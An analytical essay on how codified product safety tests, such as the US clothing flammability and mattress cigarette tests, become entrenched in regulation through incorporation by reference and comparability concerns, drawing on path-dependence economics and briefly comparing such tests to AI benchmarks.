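# How codified test procedures become entrenched in product safety regulation, and whether AI evaluations would be

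## Codified tests and what it means for one to be entrenched

A codified test procedure is a test that a law or regulation lays down, either by printing it in full or by citing a document that contains it. A government can forbid the sale of any product that fails a laboratory test of this kind, as American rules do for clothing, mattresses, bicycle helmets and cars, among many other products. Alternatively, it can forbid the sale of dangerous goods in general terms and leave makers, inspectors and courts to decide what counts as dangerous in a toaster, for example.

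Codified tests are attractive because they offer certainty: a manufacturer can find out before shipping whether a product is legal, and different laboratories should reach the same answer. But the result is only a proxy for the harm that lawmakers care about, and it can be a poor proxy from the start or become one as products change.

### The parts of a test

The US test for flammable clothing is convenient to analyze because it is old, short and public. Its current text, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Standard for the Flammability of Clothing Textiles*, covers nearly everything people wear except most hats, gloves and shoes.

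The specimen is a strip of fabric 50 mm by 150 mm. A technician dries it in an oven at 105 °C for half an hour and cools it over a drying agent, so that humidity in the laboratory does not alter the result. The apparatus is a draught-proof metal box containing a rack that holds the strip at 45 degrees, a butane jet built around a hypodermic needle, and a cotton sewing thread stretched across the strip 127 mm above the point where the flame touches the fabric.

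The laboratory touches a 16 mm flame to the lower end of the strip for one second. The fire climbs the strip and burns through a thread, which drops a small weight that stops the clock, giving the burn time to a tenth of a second. The laboratory repeats this on several strips, and again on fabric that has been dry-cleaned once and washed once to remove any flame-resistant finish that would not last. A mill may sell plain fabric for clothing if its burn time is at least 3.5 seconds; below that, the fabric is legally "dangerously flammable". Fabrics with a raised surface, such as velvet, fail only if they burn in under 4 seconds and the base cloth also catches fire.

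A test's procedure and its pass mark can change independently. An early description of the same test, from NIST's predecessor, gave 4 seconds as the threshold for hazardous fabric. Congress lowered it to 3.5 seconds for plain fabrics in 1954, which did not require rebuilding any test chambers.

### How a method becomes a duty

The clothing test began as Commercial Standard 191-53, which the Department of Commerce published for voluntary use by the textile trade. In 1953 Congress passed the Flammable Fabrics Act, which banned clothing "so highly flammable as to be dangerous when worn by individuals" and made the commercial standard the mandatory test for identifying it. According to the background section of the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Standard for the Flammability of Clothing Textiles* (2022), Congress allowed agencies to issue new flammability standards by regulation in 1967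 and transferred that power to the Commission in 1972. The Commission then codified the old test in its own regulations in 1975.

For the first fourteen years, no official could replace the test. Under the original law, reproduced in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Text of the Flammable Fabrics Act of 1953*, a Secretary of Commerce who found the standard inadequate could only report to Congress and propose legislation.

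Private committees write the content of many codified tests. AATCC, an association of textile chemists, wrote the washing step in the clothing test as a voluntary consensus standard, a technical document from a private body that binds nobody until a law or contract adopts it. The Commission incorporated the standard by reference, meaning that it cited the document instead of reprinting it, and the 2021 edition has had the force of law since April 2024.

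The Commission does let a firm guarantee its fabric using a different test, provided that the substitute fails identical specimens at least as often as the official test does. The substitute is judged against the official test, not against burn injuries, so one that tracked injuries better but failed fewer fabrics would not qualify.

Other systems give makers more freedom. Under the UK system described in the government's *Product safety* (2025), the law sets essential safety requirements, and a product that meets a government-designated standard is presumed to satisfy them unless shown otherwise. Makers may prove compliance by other means, though using the designated standard is often cheaper.

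Five US federal agencies matter for what follows. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household goods. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for vehicles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, including in advertising. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes and enforces rules for workplaces. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, develops measurement methods and has no regulatory role. Among private bodies, ASTM writes standards for materials and consumer goods, SAE for vehicles, and UL mainly for electrical and fire safety. Accreditation bodies check that a laboratory can competently run a given test.

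### What entrenchment is

A codified test is entrenched if it stays in force even though a feasible test predicts harm better and the people who could adopt that test know about it.

Age is the most common false sign of entrenchment. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Standard for the Flammability of Clothing Textiles* (2008) amended a clothing test whose text was badly out of date. The flammability tester and soap it specified were no longer sold. Its dry-cleaning step used a suspected carcinogen in an open vessel, which broke federal environmental rules, and the Commission's own staff had stopped using that step in 1986. Laboratories had meanwhile used equivalent equipment and methods, and the Commission expected the amendment to change neither test results nor fire safety. The illegal step stayed in the regulation for 22 years after staff abandoned it, but no better predictor of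 burns was available to replace the test.

A lax pass mark is a different fault. Someone who thinks that 3.5 seconds lets through dangerous cloth may be right, but they are objecting to the number and can ask for 5 seconds in the same box with the same thread.

The hardest cases are those in which experts disagree about whether a better test exists. In 1976 the National Bureau of Standards reported on a clothing standard it was drafting for the Commission, based on how fast a fabric ignites, how much heat it transfers and how closely the garment fits. The Commission still uses a test that measures how fast a flame travels up a strip of fabric. Heat transfer seems more closely related to burns than flame speed does, but the bureau listed areas where its work was unfinished, and the draft, though promising, was still some way from being a proven test.

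Injury counts do not settle whether the clothing test is entrenched. Deaths in fires where clothing ignited first fell from 311 in 1980 to 129 in 2004, according to the Commission's 2008 rule. The test hardly changed in those years, so the fall was probably due more to other causes. The question remains open, and anyone who claims the test is entrenched has to show that a particular rival test would have done better.

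### What economists learned from keyboards

The definition depends heavily on what counts as "feasible". Economists have debated much the same question in work on path dependence, the idea that an outcome can depend on the order of past events as well as on present costs and preferences.

The standard example of entrenchment is the typewriter keyboard. According to David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys in the years around 1870 to stop the typebars from jamming. By the 1890s better machines had removed the reason for the layout, yet the industry was settling on it. David gave three causes: a typewriter was worth more if typists had trained on its layout, each new user made the layout cheaper for everyone else, and typists could not easily unlearn it. The trained technicians, shared records and single-purpose equipment behind a codified test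 are counterparts to these causes.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave the idea a general form. One of his examples fits in a small table showing what an adopter gains from each of two technologies, depending on how many people have already adopted that technology.

| Previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
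| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first person compares 10 with 4 and takes A. The eleventh compares 11 with 4, because B still has no users, and also takes A, as does everyone after that. With a hundred users, A's payoff is 20, while B's would have been 34. The group is stuck with the worse technology, although nobody has made a mistake.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the trap depends on odd assumptions. If people can see the table and expect a hundred users, they choose B from the start. If someone owns B, the owner can pay early users to join and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguished three situations that had all been called "lock-in". In the first, a past choice persists but does no harm. In the second, it turns out badly in a way that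 nobody could have foreseen. In the third, it persists although people knew of a better arrangement and could have reached it at a cost below the benefit. They count only the third, which they call remediable, as a failure.

They also doubted that anyone had documented a case of it in a market. In a later survey, *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) traced most of the claims for the rival Dvorak keyboard to Dvorak's own writings, and found that Dvorak himself, as a Lieutenant Commander, had been in charge of the Navy study usually cited in its favour.

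David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, objected that this standard excludes nearly every case by definition. If a failure counts only when escape would be worthwhile even after all the costs of negotiating and organising it, rational people would already have escaped. He added that the cost of escape may itself result from the earlier choice.

Liebowitz and Margolis are right to rule out hindsight. A regulator in 1953 did nothing wrong by failing to adopt an instrument that nobody had built, so the question is always what people knew at a given date. David's objection holds for costs, however. The cost of changing a test should include new equipment, retesting and the loss of comparable records, but not the delay and expense of the agency's own amendment procedure. Slow procedure is one of the suspected causes of entrenchment, and counting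 it as a cost of change would make every old test look more reasonable as the procedure got slower. Liebowitz and Margolis would count it, so fewer tests would qualify as entrenched on their accounting.

That leaves three questions to ask about a codified test at a given date:

- Does a test exist that predicts the harm better?
- Do the people who could change the rule know this?
- Would the gain in safety be worth the cost of changing over?

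The test is entrenched only if the answer to all three is yes.

In an invented example, a 1962 rule for stepladders requires a technician to load each tread with 200 kg for a minute, and the ladder passes if nothing bends. Engineers have since built a far more sophisticated rig that flexes a ladder fifty thousand times under a shifting load. But the ladders that collapse in people's homes are the ones with weak treads, and both tests fail the same models. Although the 1962 test is more than sixty years old, it is not entrenched, because the new rig doesn't predict any collapses that the old test misses.

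Another invented example is a 1968 rule for portable heaters. The technician tips the heater onto a steel plate, and it passes if the plate stays below a set temperature. Steel carries heat away and carpet holds it in, and most of the fires start on carpet. Fifteen years ago a government laboratory tipped forty approved models onto carpet. Six set it alight, and those six account for most of the fires on record. The test is entrenched because the regulator has had the report ever since and has kept the steel plate, though changing the test would cost $5 million once and prevent fires that cost $20 million a year. If the heaters had almost vanished from the shops and the fires cost $50,000 a year, keeping the steel plate would be sensible, even though the test would predict fires just as badly.

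### AI evaluations as tests

An AI evaluation is a procedure for measuring what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find flaws in software or whether it misleads its users. A benchmark is an AI evaluation made of a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, such as five hundred programming problems and the share that the system solves. Most parts of a laboratory test have an equivalent in a benchmark. The specimen is one version of a model at particular settings, the apparatus is the software that feeds it tasks, and the measured quantity is the score. Many benchmarks have no pass mark until a legislator or a company sets one. Benchmarks and laboratory tests also differ in how long they stay useful. Cotton burns much as it did in 1953, but a model that was trained on a benchmark's tasks may score well for that reason alone, and the benchmark can stop predicting anything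 useful within a year or two.

### Why an agency might keep a worse test

Typists could not all switch keyboards at once. An agency can move every laboratory on the same day, so the coordination problem in the keyboard story should trouble it less. On the other hand, nobody gets rich by supplying a better regulation, and Liebowitz and Margolis themselves were less confident that law escapes bad paths than that markets do. Five mechanisms might hold a worse test in place:

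- Incorporation by reference can keep one dated edition of a private standard in force after its publisher has replaced it.
- Comparability gives regulators and makers a reason to stay with the test that produced their earlier results.
- Switching costs fall on laboratories and makers that have already paid for equipment, training and certificates tied to the old test.
- Legal protection for products that pass gives makers a stake in the test that protects them.
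- Slow rulemaking can lead an agency to put off an amendment that it would otherwise make.

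## How naming a test in law fixes one edition of it

A private committee can revise its test method whenever its members agree, but a US regulation that cites the method stays with the edition it cited until the agency amends the regulation. Citing a method this way, called incorporation by reference, is the most visible reason old tests remain in American law, though on its own it explains less than it seems to.

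### How a private document becomes binding

Federal agencies must publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which collects the rules in force. The Freedom of Information Act lets an agency cite a document published elsewhere instead of reprinting it, if the people it affects can reasonably obtain it and the Director of the Federal Register approves. The document then binds people as if the agency had printed it.

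The Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018) sets out the steps. The agency chooses an edition, and its proposed rule summarises the document and explains how the public can get it. After the comment period, at least 20 working days before it wants to publish the final rule, the agency sends the office's director a signed letter, a complete copy of the standard and the draft rule. The letter gives the standard's number, title, date and version, and lists every paragraph of the regulation that relies on it. The director's staff check that these details are exact and that the document is available. They do not judge the quality of the test or advise on which edition to use. Approval covers one version in one section of the CFR, so the agency has to ask again to use the same edition in another section.

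Section 51.1(f) of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits a reference to one edition of a publication: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." If ASTM publishes a better version of a cited test, the old version remains the law until the agency amends its rule and obtains a new approval. This is called a static reference, unlike a dynamic reference, which would adopt whatever edition is current.

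Even the handbook's examples of how to identify a standard correctly include old editions. One is an SAE test of electric-vehicle range that SAE had cancelled in October 2002. Another is a shipping regulation that cites 1972 standards for offshore cranes.

According to the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), the office tried to force agencies to review incorporated documents by approving them one year at a time from 1979 to 1982, but gave up because yearly review was neither practical nor efficient. When a commenter later asked for an expiry date on approvals, the office refused. It cannot amend another agency's regulations, and it has no authority to decide that a newer edition would serve the same purpose as an older one.

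### Why agencies borrow their tests

Agencies cite private standards partly because Congress and the White House have told them to. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in place of their own wherever that is practical and lawful, and Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, gives detailed instructions. The policy saves public money and lets agencies draw on the work of engineers they could not afford to employ. But the circular also requires a regulation to give the cited standard's date of issue (Bremer 2013), which ties the agency to that edition.

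This has produced a very large number of dated references. In 2026, NIST's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* held 20,562 citations of 8,719 distinct standards. About 72% of the citations are to an edition from 2014 or earlier, or to one with no recorded year, and about 11% are to an edition from 1984 or earlier, or to an undated one. These shares come from sorting the citations from newest to oldest, which reaches 2014 by entry 5,651 and 1984 by entry 18,301.

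These shares are rough. Many of the entries from the early 1980s are state rules on injecting waste underground, not product tests. A standard counts five times if five parts of the CFR cite it. The years are unreliable too. For example, NIST files a 2006 standard for measuring fluid flow under 2014 because its publisher reaffirmed it then without changing it. A commenter on the Office of the Federal Register's 2014 rule estimated that two-thirds of incorporated standards dated from 1995 or earlier, a figure the office reported without endorsing. Even an exact count would not show how many of the old editions are outdated, meaning that a better successor exists.

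### Two old references

Congress wrote an especially rigid static reference into the Flammable Fabrics Act of 1953. The Act named a single dated document, and any change needed a new law. Congress passed one the following year to lower the pass mark for plain fabrics, so even this arrangement could be changed fairly quickly if legislators cared enough.

In 1967 Congress let agencies change the standard themselves, so the law no longer fixed one edition of the test. The test is now in the CPSC's own regulations, as part 1610 of title 16, so the burn test itself does not depend on an outside publisher, and the Commission can propose to change any part of it. The Commission has not changed the flame, the angle or the pass mark. Static reference may explain why the test survived until 1967, but it has survived since then for some other reason.

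The washing step does rely on an outside document. The Commission's 2008 amendment cited a 2006 AATCC method, and by the early 2020s laboratories were finding it hard to buy washing machines that matched it. In 2024 the Commission moved to AATCC's 2021 procedure. The lag of about sixteen years affected a minor step, and it probably made work harder for laboratories without much changing anyone's risk of burns.

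OSHA's references were far more numerous. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the new agency two years to adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards without the usual public comment. OSHA adopted them in bulk in May 1971, a month after the Act took effect. Many dated from the 1960s and came from the National Fire Protection Association or from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves standards that other bodies write. Committees had written the consensus standards as voluntary good practice, and OSHA made them mandatory. In 1978 it revoked hundreds of provisions that it thought had little to do with safety.

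OSHA has updated the remaining references unevenly. Employers had to supply safety glasses that met ANSI's 1968 standard until OSHA substituted the 1989 edition in 1994, and the agency has since added later editions. The forklift rule still cited a 1969 design standard in February 2022, when OSHA proposed to add the 2018 edition. Overhead cranes installed since August 1971 must still meet an ANSI code from 1967. Most of these requirements cover how to build a machine, and fewer are laboratory tests, but the reference works the same way for both.

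Congress let OSHA adopt standards in 1971 with very little procedure, but OSHA has had to go through full rulemaking to replace one ever since.

Regulators can make allowances for newer editions without changing the rule. An employer who follows a newer edition is technically breaking the rule, but OSHA can record this as a "de minimis" violation, one with no direct bearing on safety. The employer has no right to this leniency, and Bremer notes that the citation still carries a stigma, even if nobody sells equipment that meets the old edition any more. The Coast Guard, which approves marine equipment before sale, has a neater solution. It can accept a design built to a later edition if the maker shows that the product is at least as effective.

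### References that update themselves

The FTC updates the tests in its insulation rule more directly. The rule requires sellers to base their claims about R-value, a measure of resistance to heat flow, on ASTM tests. Under section 460.7 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a new ASTM version automatically replaces the old one 90 days after ASTM publishes it. During those 90 days, the Commission's staff or anyone the change affects can petition the Commission to refuse it or to reopen the matter. An ASTM committee can therefore change a federal test without an FTC vote. This provision is in tension with section 51.1(f), which allows only the approved edition.

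Congress gave the CPSC a similar default in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. It applies to durable products for infants and toddlers, such as cribs and safety gates, once the Commission has made a private standard mandatory. When the standards body revises the standard, it notifies the Commission, which has 90 days to reject the revision on the ground that it does not improve safety. If the Commission does nothing, the revision becomes law 180 days after the notice. Bremer describes a nearly identical provision in the same Act for ASTM's toy standard.

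In February 2022, for example, the CPSC made ASTM's 2021 standard for crib mattresses mandatory, with six changes of its own. ASTM had already published a revision in September 2021, so the regulation cited a superseded edition on the day it appeared. One of the CPSC's changes added a firmness test, taken from an Australian and New Zealand standard, because babies can suffocate on soft mattresses. Another added a test that strikes sprung mattresses repeatedly to see whether a coil breaks and pokes through.

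The agency's staff kept working with the ASTM committee on the differences, and ASTM's 2025 edition, F2933-25, contains both tests. It also requires the firmness rig to have a bullseye level or two linear levels, instead of one linear level, and requires technicians to flatten loose fabric before they place the rig. Mattresses must rest for at least 24 hours before testing, up from 8, so that an underinflated mattress does not pass a test it would fail at full size.

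ASTM notified the Commission of the revision on 4 November 2025. The Commission asked the public whether it improved safety and received four comments. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Crib Mattresses* (2026) announced in February that the new edition would become mandatory on 3 May, 180 days after ASTM's notice, unless a significant adverse comment arrived by mid-March. The Commission kept three of its own provisions that ASTM had not adopted. One is a check for corner gaps that can trap a baby after a shrunken sheet has squeezed the mattress.

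CPSC has updated its rules for other nursery products in the same way. Its *Safety Standard for Gates and Enclosures* (2026) replaced a 2022 edition with one from 2025. The testing company Bureau Veritas reported in *U.S. CPSC Publishes Direct Final Rule for Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2026) that the crib rule was moving from a 2019 edition to a 2025 one, which adds requirements for mesh sides.

The Commission has not accepted every revision. In a July 2012 memorandum, CPSC staff recommended rejecting a revision of the toddler bed standard while letting two others take effect (CPSC, 2012). The CPSC adopted a 2019 revision of the standard for children's folding chairs, but the commissioners voted unanimously in November 2022 to reject a later one, according to a statement by the agency's chair (Hoehn-Saric, 2022).

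The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids most of the problem for medical devices by not making the standards compulsory. Under a 1997 law, it keeps a list of recognised standards. A maker can declare that a device conforms to one of them, and the declaration replaces some of the evidence the FDA would otherwise ask for. The FDA can recognise a new edition by notice, without amending a regulation, and it often accepts the old edition as well for a transition period. The list is easy to update largely because makers may submit data from another method instead.

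Voluntary lists have drawbacks, however. Bremer advises agencies against moving their references from binding rules into guidance just to make updating easier. An agency may struggle to penalise a firm that ignores guidance, and firms may come to treat it as binding even though the public had no chance to comment on it.

Australia has considered how to update compulsory standards automatically. Its consumer law fixed the edition of any standard that a mandatory rule cited, and some rules had fallen 10 to 20 years behind, according to the Australian Treasury's *Supporting business through improvements to mandatory standards regulation* (2024). Officials amended the rule for projectile toys in June 2020 to accept the latest editions, but the Australian standard changed again that December. They had to consult again and amend the rule in July 2021 for what the Treasury called relatively minor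 updates. Sellers also had to withdraw portable pools, which were then destroyed, because their warnings, though correct, lacked an alert symbol that the rule required.

In October 2024 the government proposed to let mandatory rules cite standards as their publishers update them "from time-to-time". Only 8 of the 59 organisations and individuals who had commented on the options preferred to keep the law unchanged. The Treasury's argument is mainly financial. Across six recent reviews, the Australian consumer regulator estimated that updating old references would benefit business by an average of about A$2.8 million a year per rule. This is good evidence that references to a fixed edition cost businesses money, but much weaker evidence that they injure people, since many of the products kept off the market had passed tests of similar strictness overseas.

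### Who makes the law when a committee revises it

The main objection to dynamic references is that they hand lawmaking to private committees. Standards committees answer to their members rather than to Congress, the president and the courts, as agencies do, and manufacturers often sit on the committees that write standards for their own products. If a committee's next edition automatically becomes law, its members can change their own legal duties without anyone else having a right to comment first.

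The US Supreme Court took a similar objection seriously in *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936), when it struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners fix wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 2011, OSHA gave the same kind of reason for refusing to cite "the latest edition" of any standard, saying that this would delegate the government's authority to private bodies and deprive the public of the comment period the law requires. A static reference does not raise the problem, because the agency adopts an existing text that it has had the chance to read.

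Bremer rejects pure dynamic reference, partly for this reason and partly because people should be able to find out what the law is on a given day. A committee may also change a standard in a way that suits industry but not the agency. Yet Bremer favours statutes like the children's product law, because the agency makes the final decision. The courts have made much the same distinction. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a later coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a federal commission decided on them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept the power to decide.

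A power to reject revisions is a weaker check than a duty to approve them, though. An agency that is short of staff may let 90 days pass without reading the revision properly, and the committee's text then becomes law by default. In Australia, Kidsafe, a child-safety charity, and the Consumers' Federation of Australia had a similar worry. They insisted that the regulator keep control of mandatory standards, and the government dropped an option that would have admitted overseas standards with no prior review.

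The reply is fairly convincing for the CPSC, which sends staff to the committees, invites comments, publishes its reasons and has sometimes refused. It would be less convincing for an agency with thousands of references and few engineers. The FTC's version has the same risk because it depends on someone noticing a change in time to file a petition.

### What a static reference does without help

Regulations that use static reference age at different rates, so static reference alone does not freeze a test. The crib mattress rule, which names only F2933-25, and the forklift rule both contain static references that comply with section 51.1(f). The crib mattress rule moved from a 2021 edition to a 2025 one within months of ASTM's notice, while the forklift rule still cited a 1969 edition when OSHA proposed to change it more than half a century later. The rules differ in how hard they are to amend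 and in who has to act to prevent an amendment.

Most agencies have a faster alternative to a full rulemaking, which can take years. In a direct final rule, the agency skips the proposal and publishes the amendment with a date on which it takes effect unless someone files an adverse comment. Bremer found that several agencies had used this method successfully to update references. Because a single adverse comment can block the amendment, agencies avoid the method if they expect any controversy. OSHA may not be able to use it at all, because Congress requires it to follow extra procedures. People are more likely to object to a revision that changes which products pass than to one that corrects a diagram, so direct final rules work least well for the most important changes.

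An agency may also have good reason to keep citing an old edition. Standards bodies revise on a schedule, and a new edition may differ too little to justify the work of updating the regulation. It may also be worse, as the CPSC concluded about the folding chairs. Citing a superseded edition is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment until somebody compares what the two editions predict.

Static reference still matters because it determines which edition applies when an agency does nothing. With 8,719 standards to watch, agencies will often do nothing. Under section 51.1(f) that keeps the old edition in force, while under the 2008 children's product law it brings in the new one. Keeping the old edition by default can preserve a test for decades if the rule is hard to amend, but does little harm if amendment is easy.

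Even a dynamic reference would not replace every old test, because it follows the publications of one standards body. If that body's committee keeps an old method, the method stays in the law. ASTM's 2021 crib mattress standard, for example, lacked a firmness test from Australia and New Zealand that the CPSC wanted. The CPSC had to add the test to its regulation by rulemaking before ASTM adopted it.

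## Why regulators want new results to match old ones

People who want a new test to be comparable with the old one may want different things.

Statisticians want a continuous series of measurements, so that this year's figure means the same as the figure from 1990, and so do officials who have to show whether a rule is working. Others want the same products to pass and fail as before. If an agency can promise this, it may be able to change its test without reopening the argument about how strict the rule should be. Safety groups want to know that the rule has not become laxer, and manufacturers want to know that it has not become stricter. Manufacturers also want to avoid retesting products that are already approved, however new designs are treated.

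An agency can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. It can convert old figures to a new scale, which keeps the series going even if dozens of products switch from pass to fail. It can exempt existing products from a new test that many of them would fail. Or it can require every firm to retest products that the agency expects to pass again.

A change in how something is measured can easily be mistaken for a change in the thing itself. A staff memorandum in CPSC's *Standard for the Flammability of Mattresses and Mattress Pads, SRM 1196a Cigarette* (2021) estimates that fires started by smoking materials igniting a mattress or bedding killed an average of 140 Americans a year from 2012 to 2014 and 200 a year from 2015 to 2017. But in 2015 the staff had begun to investigate fatal fires with a vague recorded cause, and many that fire departments had coded as "hot ember or ash" turned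 out to be cigarette fires. When the staff recalculated the later average without these corrections, they got 160, so better checking accounts for about two-thirds of the apparent rise.

### The mattress test and its cigarette

The US test for whether a cigarette will make a mattress smoulder illustrates all of these wishes, because it depended on a cigarette that its manufacturer stopped making.

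The Department of Commerce issued the mattress test, now 16 CFR part 1632, in 1972 under the Flammable Fabrics Act. In a draught-free space, a technician places 18 lit cigarettes on each mattress surface, some on the bare fabric and some on a sheet, and lets them burn to the end. The mattress fails if the char spreads more than two inches from any cigarette. If a cigarette goes out early, the technician has to light another. The regulation requires six surfaces, but since 2006 the CPSC has accepted two, so a full test uses at least 36 cigarettes. The maker tests a prototype of each design and can then sell any number of mattresses that match it.

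The regulation described the cigarette by its length, weight, tobacco density and lack of a filter. It named no brand, but laboratories used unfiltered Pall Malls, which government researchers had identified in the early 1970s as the most severe smouldering source on the market.

In 2004 American states began to require "fire-safe" cigarettes. Most have bands of less porous paper that put the cigarette out if nobody is smoking it. In early 2008 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds told the CPSC that it would make Pall Mall fire-safe too, and the CPSC engaged NIST to develop a replacement.

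Laboratories rate a cigarette's ignition strength from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of cigarettes that burn their full length when left on a standard surface. Fire-safe cigarettes must score below 25. NIST found that the Pall Malls used in the old test had scored anywhere from 35 to 95, depending on the year of manufacture, so there was no single strength for a replacement to match. Nobody had measured the 1972 cigarettes.

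NIST aimed for the strong end of the range because the original researchers had wanted the most severe source. Its replica, Standard Reference Material (SRM) 1196, went on sale in September 2010 with an ignition strength of about 90. NIST certifies the properties of such materials so that laboratories can rely on them. The CPSC required the replica from September 2012.

According to CPSC's *Revision of Ignition Source Specification* (2011), two trade associations, including the mattress makers' International Sleep Products Association (ISPA), objected that the replica made the rule stricter, because the Pall Malls of 2007 and 2008 had scored only 30 to 50. The CPSC replied that it was keeping to the intent of the 1972 standard. State fire marshals supported the agency because they thought a weaker cigarette would make the rule less effective.

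Both sides could claim to be defending continuity. The trade associations wanted results to match those of the last few years, while the CPSC wanted them to match what its predecessors had intended. The practical difference was probably smaller than it looks from the scores, because a cigarette that goes out does not count as a pass. With weak cigarettes, the laboratory mainly spends more time and uses more of them, though those that burn to the end may also give off less heat.

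### Replacing the replica

NIST had SRM 1196 made in one production run and expected it to last more than a decade. It ran out in late 2018, partly because ASTM, the National Fire Protection Association and the state of California had adopted it for their own tests.

NIST had already looked for an ignition source that would be easier to replace than the cigarette. *Investigation of Surrogate Smoldering Ignition Sources for Testing Soft Furnishings* (Gann, Bruns and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of electric heater cartridges, hot pieces of metal, and materials that smoulder, such as charcoal and cotton rope. The heaters were impractical for routine testing, and commercial versions of the smouldering materials did not ignite fabrics consistently enough. Hot metal slugs looked the most promising, but comparing them with the cigarette required fabrics that ignite only some of the time, because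 a fabric that always or never ignites gives the same result with either source. The team could not find enough such fabrics and advised NIST to order more cigarettes.

A metal slug might have given more consistent results than a cigarette, and it would not have depended on a tobacco company. The team gave up on it largely because they doubted they could prove it equivalent to the cigarette, although nobody had shown that it predicted fires any worse.

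Ordering more cigarettes was difficult too. Manufacturers told NIST that making an unfiltered cigarette would mean serious downtime while they reconfigured their machines. In December 2018, with the replicas gone, the CPSC let laboratories use unfiltered fire-safe cigarettes bought in shops. NIST eventually found a manufacturer and began selling SRM 1196a, with an ignition strength of 95.6, in February 2020. From September 2020, the CPSC no longer accepted tests with fire-safe cigarettes.

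### Showing that two cigarettes are equivalent

CPSC staff tested the two replicas against each other in the winter of 2019–20. They placed 36 cigarettes of each kind, in randomised order, on a mattress pad, a sample of ticking (the outer fabric of a mattress) and a mattress that did not comply with the standard. Then they counted how many cigarettes left a char longer than two inches.

| Material | Failures with SRM 1196 | Failures with SRM 1196a | Difference in percentage points | 90% confidence interval |
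|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress pad | 21 of 36 | 25 of 36 | +11 | −6 to +28 |
| Ticking | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 0 | −13 to +13 |
| Non-compliant mattress | 32 of 36 | 27 of 36 | −14 | −30 to +2 |

A 90% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value nine times in ten. The staff had decided in advance to count the cigarettes as equivalent if all three intervals stayed within 35 percentage points of zero, and they did. Tammy Massie, the CPSC analyst who wrote up the study, pointed out that equivalent does not mean identical.

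A margin of 35 points is wide for a test in which a single bad char fails the mattress. If a borderline mattress has a 1% chance of failing at each cigarette, it passes a test with 36 cigarettes about 70% of the time. If a new cigarette raised that chance to 3%, the mattress would pass only about a third of the time, and a study of this size would be very unlikely to detect the change. The staff also tested compliant mattresses and saw no failures in 33 attempts with either cigarette, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 9%.

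The staff's conclusion is probably still right, mainly because SRM 1196a is physically almost a copy of SRM 1196, with similar length, mass and strength, the same kind of paper and no filter. NIST had found the two comparable within a much tighter margin of 5% on uniform laboratory surfaces, but the CPSC staff argued that real mattress materials vary too much for a margin that tight. Across all three materials, the old cigarette produced 88 failures and the new one 87.

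In the final rule (Federal Register, 2021), the CPSC called SRM 1196a a "safety-neutral" replacement and told makers that they did not need to retest existing prototypes. The new cigarettes cost nearly twice as much as the old ones, but even in the most expensive case the CPSC considered, a firm would pay only about $476 more a year. Retesting every design would have cost far more. The finding also helped the agency show, as the Flammable Fabrics Act requires, that the amendment's benefits were in reasonable proportion to its costs, because there is little to compare when no product changes from pass to fail.

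This reasoning does not apply to designs that makers tested with shop-bought fire-safe cigarettes between December 2018 and September 2020. The study compared only the two replicas with each other, so it provides no evidence that a mattress that passed with a cigarette scoring below 25 would also pass with one scoring 95.6.

### A cigarette that nobody can buy

Commenters on the 2021 rule argued that laboratories should test with fire-safe cigarettes, because shoppers can no longer buy a cigarette as strong as SRM 1196a. One suggested SRM 1082, a fire-safe reference cigarette from NIST with an ignition strength of 15.8. The CPSC answered that the test cigarette is a measuring instrument, so how it burns matters more than whether it resembles what people smoke. It added that a weaker cigarette would let mattresses that smoulder more easily pass, and that fire-safe cigarettes would often go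 out before the test was complete.

The point about cigarettes going out is the weakest part of this reply. It shows that fire-safe cigarettes don't suit the current procedure, which the CPSC could rewrite. The safety argument is better. Gann and colleagues explain that the case for fire-safe laws assumed that laboratories would keep testing furnishings with strong cigarettes while smokers dropped weaker ones, and that this difference would save lives. State laws also allow up to a quarter of a brand's test cigarettes to burn their full length, and those may behave much like an old Pall Mall.

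Still, nobody knows how much the strength of the test cigarette affects the number of deaths. The beds that burn in any one year vary in age, and their makers tested them with cigarettes of different strengths, so researchers cannot link a fire to the cigarette used to test that bed.

The mattress industry's larger complaint is that the cigarette test is unnecessary. In June 2005 the CPSC asked the public whether a separate open-flame standard, part 1633, would make it redundant. That standard took effect in July 2007. ISPA began a research project with NIST to answer the question, but ended it in 2009 because of problems with the test materials. In 2011 the CPSC's staff knew of no data showing that the open-flame test does enough to prevent cigarette fires. On present evidence, the cigarette test is not entrenched, because nobody has shown that another test predicts these fires better.

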